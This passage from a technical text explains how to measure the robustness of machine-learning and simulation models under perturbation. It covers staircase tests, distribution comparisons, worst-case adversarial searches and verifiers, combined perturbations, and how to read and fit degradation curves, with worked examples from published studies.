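Oron shows how poor such an estimate can be, using published tests of steel helicopter gears. Each trial put one gear under a load for up to 10 million cycles, and a one-up one-down staircase set the load. At 41 kilonewtons, two of five gears failed, and at 42, all four did. A small correction for bias changes these rates to 41.7% and 90%, and linear interpolation between them gives a 50% failure rate at 41.2 kilonewtons. For the load at which 5% of gears would fail, the software gives an estimate of 39.1 kilonewtons, with a 90% interval from 37.4 to 39.5, and warns against estimating so far from the staircase's target. Only one of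 the 13 trials was at 39 kilonewtons, and none was lower.

The bias arises because each result determines the next strength. If the model passes at a low strength, the staircase moves up and may never return, leaving an observed failure rate of zero. If it fails, the staircase tends to run more trials at that strength, which bring the observed failure rate back down. Oron and Flournoy find that the observed rates are nearly unbiased close to the target but too low below it and too high above it, so the curve looks steeper than it is. Their correction adds one imaginary trial at each strength and counts it as a fraction of a failure equal to the target rate. With a target of 50%, two failures in five trials become 2.5 in six.

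Two other rules are designed for a failure rate of about 5%. In both, the tester lowers the strength after every failure. Under the first rule, the tester raises it only after k passes in a row. The balance is at p^k = 1/2, where p is the pass rate, so p = 0.5^(1/k). With k = 14, p is 95.2%. Under the second rule, the tester raises the strength with probability 1/19 after each pass. At a 95% pass rate, the chance of moving up is then 0.95/19 = 0.05, which equals the chance of moving down.

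Both rules are slow, changing strength only about once in ten trials near the target. With k = 14, a staircase that starts ten steps too low needs at least 140 trials to reach the target, even if nothing fails. Oron and Flournoy therefore strongly recommend starting with the one-up one-down rule and switching after the first failure, which reduces that minimum to ten trials.

Some newer procedures fit a curve after every trial and run the next trial at the current best estimate of the target strength. Oron and Flournoy compared several of these procedures with staircases on 500 simulated curves, with 50 trials per run and a 90% target. The staircase was among the best at finding an acceptable strength, and its performance varied less with the starting point. Oron and Flournoy have long advocated staircases, but they have published their simulation code, so others can check the comparison.

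For a model that can process 1,000 images in seconds, using fewer trials hardly matters, and a sweep also gives the rest of the curve. Even when trials are slow or expensive, a fixed test may be enough if the user is interested in a particular strength. For example, 59 passes in a row are good evidence that the failure rate at that strength is no more than 5%, because with a higher failure rate the chance of such a run would be below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%.

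A staircase also needs independent trials, which an agent with memory may not provide. Levitt describes a check in which the tester runs two identical staircases together, giving one every trial that follows a pass and the other every trial that follows a failure. If they settle at clearly different strengths, earlier results are affecting later ones.

### Comparing distributions in a simulation

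A random simulation has no correct labels to count, and its output differs from run to run. One solution is to run it many times at each parameter value and compare the distribution of outputs with the baseline's. Hamis, Stratiev and Powathil (2019), in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models*, do this for a model of cancer cells treated with a drug that hinders DNA repair. Each simulated cell grows, divides, suffers damage and dies partly at random. The outputs are the percentage of cells with damaged DNA and the number of cells at the end.

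Their measure of difference, Â, is the estimated probability that a random run from one set gives a larger output than a random run from the other, with ties counting as half. For outputs b₁ to b_m and c₁ to c_n,

Â = [number of pairs with bᵢ > cⱼ + ½ × number of pairs with bᵢ = cⱼ] / (mn).

In one of their examples, the sets are {1, 2, 3, 2, 1} and {6, 0, 0, 2, 1}. Of the 25 pairs, the first set's value is larger in 14 and equal in 4, so Â = (14 + 2)/25 = 0.64. A value of 0.5 means neither set tends to be larger. If the direction doesn't matter, the tester replaces any value below 0.5 with 1 − Â, so the scaled measure runs from 0.5 to 1. Subtracting 0.5 then gives a deviation that is zero when neither set tends to be larger.

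Hamis and colleagues call a difference small up to 0.56, medium up to 0.64 and large up to 0.71. For two bell curves of equal width, these limits correspond to means about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations apart. The limits come from a convention in psychology, and Hamis and colleagues advise modellers to consider whether they suit the study. Â also doesn't measure how far apart the outputs are in absolute terms. If every baseline run ends with 1,000 cells and every perturbed run with 1,001, the scaled measure is 1, the largest possible difference.

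Hamis and colleagues first had to find how many runs a set needs for repeated sets of baseline runs to agree with one another. They kept the parameters at their calibrated values, which they had fitted to laboratory data. They produced 20 sets of runs at each of five sizes, 9,120 runs in all, and compared the first set of each size with the other 19. The table gives the largest scaled Â among those 19 comparisons for each size.

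| Runs per set | Damaged cells | Cell count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 300 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

They chose 100 runs, the smallest size at which both outputs stayed within 0.56. For two sets of n runs from the same model, the standard error of Â is about √[(2n + 1)/(12n²)], or 0.041 at n = 100. The scaled measure would then exceed 0.56 by chance in about one comparison in seven. With 300 runs, this would happen in about one comparison in a hundred, so a tester using 0.56 as a tolerance would be safer with 300.

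Hamis and colleagues then moved three parameters one at a time, leaving the others at their calibrated values, with 100 runs at each setting.

| Parameter | Calibrated value | Range tested | Values tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a cell enters a damaged state | 75% | 65% to 85% | 9 |
| EC₅₀, the drug concentration that gives half the maximum effect | 1 µM | 0.25 to 1.75 µM | 7 |
| γ, which sets how steeply the effect rises with concentration | 2 | 1 to 3 | 9 |

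The 25 settings took 2,500 runs. Both outputs were highly sensitive to EC₅₀. A higher probability of damage raised the share of damaged cells and lowered the cell count, as expected. Changes in γ had less effect than changes in the other two parameters.

The model's formula for DNA repair helps to explain the results. At drug concentration C, a damaged cell repairs itself with probability

1 − C^γ / (EC₅₀^γ + C^γ).

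With C = 1 and γ = 2, this probability is 6% at the lowest EC₅₀ tested, 50% at the calibrated value and 75% at the highest. A higher EC₅₀ therefore means less damage and more surviving cells. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, but its correlations agree with the formula. When all three parameters varied together, EC₅₀ had a correlation of −0.59 with damage and 0.84 with cell count.)

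The formula also shows a limit of varying one parameter at a time. When C equals EC₅₀, the repair probability is 50% whatever γ is, but γ matters more as the two concentrations move apart. The range of γ tolerated at the calibrated EC₅₀ may therefore be too wide at another EC₅₀. Hamis and colleagues note that one-at-a-time tests miss such interactions and recommend a further analysis that varies all parameters together.

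### A limit that most noise draws respect

An average over noise draws can hide occasional bad ones. The 95% error level that Levene and Harris estimated in their sweep takes these into account. For n test inputs xᵢ with correct outputs yᵢ, the mean squared error under noise ε is

MSE_ε = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ + ε))².

A network is θ-robust at noise strength σ and significance level α if θ is the smallest number for which

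P(MSE_ε ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α.

Levene and Harris set α = 0.05, so θ is the 95th percentile of the error over random draws. For classifiers, they replace the squared error with a score that compares the predicted probabilities with the correct label and equals 1 for a completely confident wrong answer.

They estimate θ by a Monte Carlo method, meaning repeated random sampling. In outline, the procedure at each strength is as follows.

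1. Add random noise of strength σ to the whole test set and compute the error.
2. Repeat with new noise many times.
3. Sort the errors and take the value that 95% of them do not exceed.

The number of draws matters because few of them fall in the top 5% of errors. With 100 draws, the estimate is the 95th smallest error, but the true 95th percentile could plausibly lie between about the 91st and the 99th smallest. For a cautious upper limit, a tester can take the largest error in 59 draws, which has about a 95% probability of being above the true 95th percentile.

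Levene and Harris ran their sweep up to σ = 1 on MNIST and four other data sets. The table covers the tests that added noise to every numeric input. It gives the noise strength at which θ, read from a fitted Gompertz curve, reached twice the baseline error.

| Data set | Strength at which θ is twice the baseline error |
|---|---|
| Cancer deaths by year | 0.055 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.073 |
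| MNIST digits | 0.15 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.30 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | not reached (1.94 times the baseline at σ = 1) |

The cancer network's only input is the calendar year, and its data run from 1990 to 2020. The standard deviation of those years is about 9, so a strength of 0.055 shifts the year by about six months. The baseline error is about 3.2 deaths per 100,000 people. Doubling the squared error raises this by a factor of √2, to 4.5, which some users might find acceptable.

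The 95% in the definition refers only to the noise. The test inputs stay the same in every draw, so θ doesn't measure how the error would change with another sample. This matters most for the cancer and vaccination data. Each dataset has 31 points, and Levene and Harris tested the networks on the same points they had used for training.

The size of the test set also affects θ directly. An average over 1,000 images varies little from one noise draw to the next, so its 95th percentile is close to its mean, but an average over 31 points varies more, and its 95th percentile can be well above the mean. Two networks with the same average error under noise can therefore have different values of θ just because one test set is larger. A fair comparison needs test sets of equal size.

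## Looking for the worst perturbation at each strength

The error level that Levene and Harris estimate holds for 95% of random noise draws. But some users need a limit that holds for every change up to a given size, including changes that random noise would almost never produce.

The calculation by Ford and colleagues showed that a well-aimed change can alter a classifier's label even when it is far smaller than the random changes the classifier tolerates. Taking more random draws does not make up for this difference. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's 1,024 pixel values by +1 or −1 and adds the results. The total is 20, and the label is correct as long as the total stays above zero. If each pixel may change by up to 0.05, the worst change lowers the total by 51. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.05 at random, most of the changes cancel, so the total moves with a standard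 deviation of only 1.6 and the label changes less than once in 10³⁰ draws.

### When the worst case is monotone

Raising the strength limit only adds perturbations to those already allowed, so for any model the worst-case deviation never decreases as the limit rises. It can therefore cross the tolerance only once, and bisection cannot converge to a later crossing.

A model that fails at one strength is certain to fail at every higher strength only if each test includes all perturbations up to its strength. Suppose a model fails on an image only when the brightness rises by between 0.09 and 0.11. It would fail a test at exactly 0.10 but pass one at exactly 0.20. It would fail a test of all shifts up to 0.20, because that range includes 0.10.

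Measured values can also break the pattern, because a search may miss at 0.20 a failure that it found at 0.10. To correct this, the tester can count a failure found at one strength as a failure at every greater strength. A proof that no failure exists at one strength also holds at every smaller strength.

### Estimates from above and below

An image's crossing point d* is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its correct label. The tester can't try every perturbation to find d*, so they bound it from above and below. A failure found at distance d shows that d* is at most d. A mathematical proof that no perturbation up to size r changes the label shows that d* is greater than r. Whether a smaller failure exists between r and d remains unresolved.

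Over a test set, the two estimates give a range for the worst-case drop in accuracy. The table uses the same invented classifier, which gets 920 of 1,000 clean images right, this time for the worst change of up to s in every pixel.

| Strength | Proof of no failure | Failure found | Unresolved | Worst-case drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 905 | 10 | 5 | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| 0.010 | 880 | 28 | 12 | 2.8 to 4.0 |
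| 0.015 | 835 | 46 | 39 | 4.6 to 8.5 |
| 0.020 | 770 | 81 | 69 | 8.1 to 15.0 |

With a tolerance of 5 points, the classifier passes at 0.010 and fails at 0.020, while 0.015 is undecided. Settling that step would take a better search, which may find more failures, or a longer attempt at proof, rather than more images. The 80 images that the classifier got wrong from the start cannot offset any losses, because making no change is an allowed perturbation and leaves them wrong.

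The same reasoning applies to numerical outputs. If the river simulation's water level changes by 8 cm in one run with 10% more inflow, the worst-case deviation at 10% is at least 8 cm. If the level can change by no more than 1 cm for each 1% change in inflow, that deviation is at most 10 cm.

### Searching for the smallest failure

A *minimum-norm search* looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label the network gives an image ("norm" is the mathematical term for a measure of size). Roughly, it uses the network's response to small changes to choose a direction, tries smaller perturbations when the label changes, and allows larger ones when it doesn't. The size of the smallest label-changing perturbation it finds is an upper estimate of d*.

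One such search per image replaces a separate test at every strength. Let dⱼ be the distance for image j, with dⱼ = 0 if the model gets the clean image wrong. For M images, the *robustness-perturbation curve* is

ρ(s) = (1/M) Σⱼ 1[dⱼ > s],

the share of images that keep a correct label under every perturbation up to s. It starts at the clean accuracy and never rises, and the worst-case drop is ρ(0) − ρ(s).

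The tester can find the crossing point by sorting the distances for the correctly labelled images. With 1,000 images and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, at most 50 of these images can fail, so the tolerated range ends at the 51st smallest distance. If the distances come from a search, this gives an upper estimate of the crossing point. The 51st smallest proven radius gives a lower estimate.

Scionis and colleagues studied how good the upper estimates are. They took 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, with 1,000 images for each, and measured perturbation size in four ways: the number of values changed, the sum of the changes, their Euclidean length and the largest single change. Their pool contained seven search algorithms, most of which they also ran from several random starting points. For each image they recorded the smallest distance any run found. The curve through these distances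 is the lowest the pool can produce, and they call it the attack frontier.

Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so they looked for combinations that need less. They measured computation in queries, each being one forward or backward pass through the network. To choose the combinations, they repeatedly gave more queries to whichever search brought the curve closest to the frontier per query. They did this with 17 of the models and checked the results on the other 13. The combinations use up to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, and each larger combination includes the smaller ones, so a tester can start with the smallest and continue later.

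The table gives results for the 13 held-out models. A score of 100% means that a combination's curve coincides with the frontier.

| Measure of size | Average score, 4,000 queries | Average score, 12,000 queries | Models on which 12,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 |
| Euclidean length | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 |
| Largest single change | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 |

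The advantage over AutoAttack is smaller at the single strength used in AutoAttack's benchmark. For the largest single change, the 12,000-query combination matched or beat AutoAttack at that strength on only 5 of the 13 models, and AutoAttack's estimate was 0.2 points lower on average.

A high score does not show that the curve is close to the true worst case, because the frontier comes from the same pool of searches. All of these searches rely on gradients (the rates at which a network's output responds to each pixel), and Scionis and colleagues say that such searches cannot faithfully evaluate models whose useful gradients are hidden or missing. The choice of search can also change a result by several percentage points. For one ImageNet model at the benchmark's Euclidean strength, accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the 12,000-query combination. The difference of 4.8 points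 is almost as large as the whole tolerance in the invented example.

The full curves also show why rankings change with the chosen strength. At the benchmark's Euclidean strength of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 model keeps 70.3% accuracy and another keeps 58.9%. Their curves cross at a higher strength, and the second model scores slightly higher, 60.4% against 59.5%, on the area under the whole curve relative to the best curve that the pool of models allows. The first model is still the better choice for a buyer who expects perturbations near 0.5.

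The measure of perturbation size matters at least as much. Of 20 CIFAR-10 models, the one that ranks first when size is measured by the largest single change ranks 16th when it is measured by Euclidean length. Its developers had trained it against perturbations limited by the first measure. A worst-case range for one measure is therefore a poor guide to the range for another.

Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save queries when comparing two models. They reject a new model if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, since more queries can only lower the new model's curve. This is sound as a comparison at 12,000 queries, but the established model's curve is also an upper estimate that a stronger search could lower. To make the rejection final, the tester would need to prove that the established model's true curve stays higher.

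### Proving that no failure exists

A *verifier* is a program that attempts such proofs. Most verifiers calculate a lower bound on how far the correct label's score exceeds every other label's score across all allowed perturbations. If the bound is above zero, no allowed perturbation can change the label. Otherwise, the model may still be safe, because the bound may be too loose.

For example, suppose the lead is x − x + 1, where x can be anything from −1 to 1. The lead is always 1. A crude method that treats the two copies of x as unrelated gives a lower bound of −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, which is too low to prove that the lead stays positive. On an interval of width w, the same method gives 1 − w. Splitting the range into four pieces of width 0.5 gives a bound of 0.5 on each piece, and the proof succeeds. This method, called *branch and bound*, calculates a bound on each piece, splits the pieces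 where the bound fails, and tries again. The number of pieces can grow enormously, which is why verifiers run out of time.

Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, use branch and bound for perturbations that change a few pixels by any amount. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion possible sets of five pixels. Their verifier covers many sets with one bound, and it samples some pieces beforehand to predict which way of splitting will be fastest. It passes any piece it can't split further to an exact solver, which either completes the proof or returns a failing image.

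At five pixels, the verifier proved 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, taking 75 seconds on average, and 85.9% on convolutional networks (the usual type for images), taking 151 seconds. The best earlier verifier in the comparison proved 42.5% and 61.4%, so this is a big improvement for one kind of perturbation. But the 13 networks classified MNIST digits, small pictures of clothing or CIFAR-10 images. None of these images were larger than 32 × 32 pixels, far smaller than the ImageNet images on which Scionis and colleagues could run their searches. For large models, a tester may well have an upper estimate but no useful lower one.

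### A runway classifier tested on a grid

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) shows how to make fewer verifier calls when two perturbations act together. The study tested an Airbus prototype, a network that sorts images taken from a taxiing aircraft into aircraft, vehicles, people and scenes with no object. The network has about 8,000 internal units and takes greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels. The study used the 1,145 of 1,342 test images that the network labelled correctly.

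Noise of strength ε changes each pixel independently by up to ε, while brightness of strength β adds the same number, between −β and β, to every pixel. To represent brightness in the verifier, Elboher and colleagues added an input to the network that shifts every pixel by the same amount. The verifier can then check noise and brightness together. It either returns a *counterexample*, meaning an allowed change that alters the label, or proves that none exists.

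The grid had five noise levels from 0 to 0.20 and six brightness levels from 0 to 0.5, or 30 combinations per image. Each strength is an upper limit, so a counterexample at one combination still holds if either strength rises, and a proof still holds if either falls. The boundary between passing and failing combinations is therefore shaped like a staircase, and the method follows it.

1. Start at the highest noise level and the lowest brightness level.
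2. If the verifier finds a counterexample, mark all higher brightness levels at this noise level as failing, and go down one noise level.
3. If it proves that there is none, mark all lower noise levels at this brightness as passing, and go up one brightness level.
4. When only one row or column is left, use bisection.

The next table shows the walk on a grid with four noise levels and five brightness levels. The first three results come from an illustration in the paper, and the rest are invented.

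| Call | Noise | Brightness | Result | Combinations settled so far, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | proof | 4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | proof | 8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | counterexample | 11 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | proof | 14 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | counterexample | 16 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | counterexample | 18 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | proof | 19 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | counterexample | 20 |

Until the walk reaches the last row or column, each call removes a whole row or column from the grid. With m levels of each perturbation, the walk needs at most 2m − 1 calls, whereas testing every combination takes m². For 20 levels, that is at most 39 calls instead of 400.

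Verifiers do not always return a result, so Elboher and colleagues limited each call to 22,500 seconds (6.25 hours) and each image to 80 hours. After a timeout, the method marks the combination as unknown, bisects the lower noise levels at the same brightness, and then moves to the next brightness level. The paper's text says this last move is the same as the one after a counterexample, but in the pseudocode it is the same as the one after a proof. The pseudocode is the version to copy. An unknown result does not settle any other combination, so the limit of 2m − 1 calls no longer holds.

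The analysis finished for 1,097 of the 1,145 images. It took 13,231 verifier calls, about 12 per image, and the method deduced 59% of the results without a call. Without timeouts, a 5 × 6 grid would need at most 10 calls per image.

Contrast needed a separate test because it multiplies pixel values, and most verifiers handle only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. Elboher and colleagues built a network for each image and used bisection to search nine contrast levels. Testing all 1,145 images took 3,915 verifier calls, and bisection let them infer the other 62% of the results without a call.

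The following results are for brightness and noise alone. The last column is what remains of the 1,097 images.

| Allowed perturbation | Counterexample found | Proof of no failure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness up to 0.2 | 53 | 1,044 | 0 |
| Brightness up to 0.3 | 84 | 1,013 | 0 |
| Brightness up to 0.5 | 139 | 958 | 0 |
| Noise up to 0.05 | 325 | 235 | 537 |
| Noise up to 0.10 | 829 | 14 | 254 |

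If the tolerance were a 5% loss among these images, the classifier would pass at a brightness of 0.2, where it loses 4.8%, and fail at 0.3, where it loses 7.7%. These figures exclude the 48 images whose analysis did not finish. If all 48 failed at 0.1, where the verifier found 24 counterexamples, the loss there would be 72 of 1,145 images, or 6.3%. A cautious tester would therefore treat even 0.1 as undecided until those images are settled.

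The classifier fails at the first step for noise, since 325 counterexamples far exceed a 5% loss. Somewhere between 21% and 70% of the images keep their label under every noise pattern up to 0.05, and the uncertainty comes entirely from unresolved cases. Noise is harder to verify than brightness because all 1,024 pixels can change independently, while a single number sets the brightness change. Proofs for brightness alone took 70 to 84 seconds on average, and the few completed for noise alone at 0.10 took 31 minutes.

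Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. Part of this difference would appear with any network. Noise up to 0.05 includes every brightness shift up to 0.05, because noise can change all the pixels by the same amount. At equal strengths, the worst noise is therefore always at least as harmful as the worst brightness shift. To compare the two weaknesses fairly, the tester would need to know how much noise and how much change in brightness the aircraft's camera encounters.

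### Combining perturbations

Two separate tolerated ranges do not show what a model tolerates when both perturbations occur. Suppose the drop in accuracy is

D = 25s₁ + 10s₂ points,

where s₁ is the noise and s₂ the brightness shift. With a tolerance of 5 points, the model tolerates noise up to 0.2 alone and brightness up to 0.5 alone. At both limits together it loses 10 points. The combinations within tolerance form a triangle with half the area of the rectangle that the separate ranges suggest. If the perturbations reinforce each other, the tolerated area is smaller still. They can also offset each other, as when one darkens an image and the other brightens it.

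For the runway classifier, the verifier found counterexamples for 325 images under noise up to 0.05 alone, 109 under brightness up to 0.4 alone, and 533 under both together. The first two groups contain at most 434 different images, so at least 99 images had a known failure only under the combination. Some of these may also have had noise failures that the verifier missed before it ran out of time.

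Testing every combination of perturbations soon becomes impractical. Ten perturbations at five levels each, plus the option of leaving each one out, give 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, combinations. Only 1,176 of these involve at most two perturbations. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) runs only these simpler tests and predicts the results of the rest.

The simplest way to predict accuracy under combined perturbations is to assume that they act independently. If accuracy is 90% under the first, 80% under the second and 70% under the third, Arif and colleagues predict 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% for all three. They propose checking the assumption by comparing predicted and measured accuracy for pairs. If the model makes errors without any perturbation, the formula counts those errors once for each perturbation. For a model with a baseline of 82% and two harmless perturbations, it gives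 67% instead of 82%. Dividing by the baseline accuracy once for each perturbation after the first corrects this. With a baseline of 92%, the prediction for the three perturbations rises from 50.4% to 59.5%.

Because many perturbations interact, TestifAI uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Arif and colleagues tried it on five tasks: recognising digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 images and objects in street scenes, and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Three perturbations at six levels each, including zero, give 216 combinations. TestifAI tests the 91 that involve at most two perturbations and predicts the results for the other 125, which involve all three.

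This saves 58% of the model runs. Stopping each test once its result appears stable raises the saving to between 62% and 83% on the four image tasks. The predictions were better than those from a forest trained on the same number of randomly chosen combinations. For CIFAR-10 and the question pairs, every error was within 5 percentage points. Across all five tasks, more than 90% of errors were within 10 points, but this figure includes the combinations used to train the forest. If all the larger errors were in the predicted combinations, up to about one in six predictions would be off by more than 10 points.

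With errors this large, the predictions can't reliably show whether a model meets a 5-point tolerance. They are more useful for choosing which combinations to test. A tester could run the combinations that the forest predicts will fall near the tolerance, along with a sample of those it predicts will be safe. Arif and colleagues recommend some tests with three perturbations when practitioners suspect strong interactions.

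The staircase walk would not be safe here because TestifAI applies each perturbation at an exact level and measures average accuracy, so a combination can lower accuracy less than one of its parts does alone. The order of the perturbations can matter too. Adding noise to an image after blurring it leaves sharp specks, whereas blurring last smooths them. With three perturbations, testing each order separately raises the number of tests from 216 to 916.

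Combinations also make it harder to set a maximum strength, because several mild changes together can make an image unrecognisable. Arif and colleagues compared two versions of a street scene whose severity levels both added up to 10. One combined four perturbations at levels 1, 1, 3 and 5, and they judged it probably realistic. The other combined three at levels 1, 4 and 5, and they judged it probably invalid. Under a limit on the sum of the levels, both would pass or both would fail, so the tester should look at the combined images.

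A tester who wants to know whether any harmful combination exists can search for one directly. Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) did this in *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* for a robot that takes used laptops apart. The robot's software has to locate screws, and a mistake can damage the laptop. The perturbation was a soft-edged patch of colour, like one that a change in lighting or a worn surface might produce. Seven numbers set the patch's position, radius, softness and colour.

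Their method, PROBE, starts with 40 random patches and improves them over 500 generations. It keeps and recombines patches that make the detector less confident, shift its boxes away from the screws, or do so with a smaller change. As a baseline, a random search tried the same number of patches, 20,000 per run. Both methods ran ten times on each of 802 images, divided among three versions of the detector. The failure rates are shares of the patches each method produced, not of the images.

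| Detector trained on | Failures, PROBE | Failures, random search | Average size of failing patches, PROBE | Average size, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 26.3% | 9.9% | 0.0112 | 0.0152 |
| Screws and other objects | 23.3% | 6.4% | 0.0135 | 0.0218 |
| Screws, other objects and fixtures | 10.4% | 1.5% | 0.0039 | 0.0152 |

Size here is the share of the image the patch covers, multiplied by the patch's strength relative to the maximum allowed. A size of 0.01 could mean full strength on 1% of the image or half strength on 2%. For the third detector, random search would have suggested that failures are rare and need a patch almost four times as large as those PROBE found. To estimate a tolerated range, a tester would use the smallest failing patch for each image instead of the average, and treat it as an upper estimate because PROBE cannot prove that no smaller one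 exists.

The detectors also failed in different ways. The first two mostly mislabeled objects, while the third mostly drew its boxes in the wrong place. Whether the robot could tolerate a misplaced box depends on how precisely its screwdriver has to be positioned, so a single limit on the failure rate would hide a difference that matters in use.

The 802 images came from the detectors' training data. Isaku and colleagues also ran both searches on 25 separate images, where PROBE's failure rates were 42.9%, 37.3% and 15.2%, all well above those in the table. The exact figures are uncertain with so few images, but they suggest that a worst-case range estimated on training images will be too wide.

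## Reading the curve and stating the range

Two models with the same crossing point can behave very differently beyond it. Suppose two classifiers each lose 5 points of accuracy at a noise strength of 0.21. At 0.25, the first has lost 6 points and the second 40. A user whose camera noise sometimes slightly exceeds 0.21 would much prefer the first.

### The shape of the curve

Many deviation curves start flat, so a small error in the perturbation strength hardly matters there. Beyond the flat stretch, the deviation may rise gradually or jump within a narrow range of strengths. According to NRTK, a gradual decline in performance is often acceptable because the model gets worse predictably, but a sudden drop, or "cliff", is particularly concerning because a small change in conditions has a large effect.

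A steeper curve also lets a tester locate the crossing point more precisely. Between noise strengths of 0.20 and 0.25, the invented classifier's drop grows by an average of about 0.7 points for every 0.01 of noise, so an uncertainty of 2.1 points in the drop becomes an uncertainty of about 0.03 in the crossing point. If the drop grew by 10 points per 0.01, the uncertainty in the crossing point would be only about 0.002.

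At high strengths the curve often reaches a ceiling, where the output no longer depends on the input. A classifier that guesses among ten equally common labels is right 10% of the time, so it can lose about 82 points from a baseline of 92%. The test is useless if the ceiling is below the tolerance. A yes/no classifier with 60% accuracy is guessing once it has lost 10 points, so it would usually pass at any strength if the tolerance were 15 points.

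In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found several of these shapes in one experiment. They tested seven robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The table gives the percentage of simulated tasks that each of four of the policies completed as motion blur increased.

| Policy | No blur | 5 pixels | 9 pixels | 15 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
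| π0.5 | 97.0 | 65.0 | 34.5 | 0.5 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 65.5 | 66.5 | 64.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 56.0 | 26.5 | 2.0 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

π0.5 and TBD-VLA perform almost the same at 5 pixels, but at 15 pixels the performance of one has collapsed while the other's has barely changed. UniVLA is near its maximum failure rate from the start.

The initial losses are suspiciously large. JPEG compression at quality 90, which is hard to see, lowered π0.5's success rate from 97% to 74.5%, and very faint image noise lowered it to 74%. The policy may really be that fragile, but a tester who sees such a drop at the weakest setting should run the perturbation code with its strength set to zero. If success stays near 75%, the cause is somewhere in the test setup.

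Training can also cause cliffs. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, plotted worst-case curves for networks trained to withstand perturbations up to a fixed size. On MNIST and on a set of clothing images, the slope changed at about that size. They suggest this could be overfitting, because training can reach its target by moving the decision boundary just past that size. If so, a test at exactly the training size would show the network at its best.

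Some studies summarize the curve's shape as a single number. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026), a comparison of biological and artificial vision, fits a straight line to accuracy across severity levels and measures abruptness as the root-mean-square distance from that line. Accuracies of 90, 70, 50 and 30% score 0. Accuracies of 90, 88, 86 and 30% score 14.8 points, as do accuracies of 90, 34, 32 and 30%. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish a model that stays accurate until the last level from one that fails at the second, so the plot is still needed.

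### Fitting a Gompertz curve

Levene and Harris describe the shape with a fitted formula. Their curves show the error level that holds for 95% of noise draws, divided by the baseline error, so a value of 2 means twice the baseline. They fit a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve common in studies of growth:

f(x) = d + (a − d) exp(−exp(−b(x − c))).

Here x is the noise strength, and the four parameters have these meanings:

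- a is the ceiling that the curve approaches under strong noise
- d is the floor that it starts from
- b sets how quickly it rises
- c is the strength at which it rises fastest.

Levene and Harris identify a slow-growth region that ends at a "knee", where the curve bends upwards most sharply. The formula puts it at

x_knee = c − 0.962/b.

For MNIST, this gives 0.399 − 0.962/4.541 = 0.187. The table covers the tests that added noise to every numeric input. Heights are multiples of the baseline error, and the last column is calculated from the fitted parameters.

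| Data set | a | b | c | Strength at the knee | Height at the knee | Height at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 242 | 1.71 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 17.6 | 94 |
| Flu vaccination | 93 | 2.04 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 6.8 | 52 |
| Heart disease | 2.2 | 2.82 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Breast cancer | 10 | 1.30 | 0.70 | none | n/a | 5.2 |
| MNIST digits | 31 | 4.54 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 2.8 | 29 |

For breast cancer the formula puts the knee slightly below zero, so the curve has no flat start. (In the cancer-death and vaccination fits, d is practically zero. The exponents printed in the paper seem to have lost a minus sign.)

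At the knee, a Gompertz curve has always risen 7.3% of the way from floor to ceiling. "Slow growth" is therefore relative to the ceiling, and for cancer deaths it includes errors of up to 17.6 times the baseline. Levene and Harris therefore recommend a limit of twice the baseline error for the cancer-death and vaccination data, and the knee for the three classification data sets. Even for MNIST, the knee is at 2.8 times the baseline error, so a user who can accept only a doubling has to stop at 0.15 instead of 0.19. The knee is useful for describing the curve's shape, but its position depends on how the model behaves under strong noise, which is unrelated to how much error the user can accept.

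The same difficulty affects their robustness index, which rescales every curve to run from 0 to 1 and measures the share of the noise range where it lies below the others. Rescaling removes the curve's height, which is what a tolerance limits. The index ranks the cancer-death network first and the MNIST network last, yet the cancer-death network doubles its error at a noise strength of 0.055, lower than for any other network. The heart disease network never doubles its error but ranks fourth of five.

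A fitted curve can reasonably estimate a crossing point between measured strengths if there are measurements close by on both sides and the curve passes near them. A high R² (the share of the variation that the curve explains) doesn't guarantee that it does. All five fits in the table have an R² above 0.99, but with no noise the height must be 1, and the formula gives 0.63 for MNIST and 1.25 for cancer deaths. R² depends mostly on the large errors at high strengths, so a misfit near the tolerance hardly lowers it. The tester should compare the curve with the measurements around the tolerance, then measure at the estimated crossing point.

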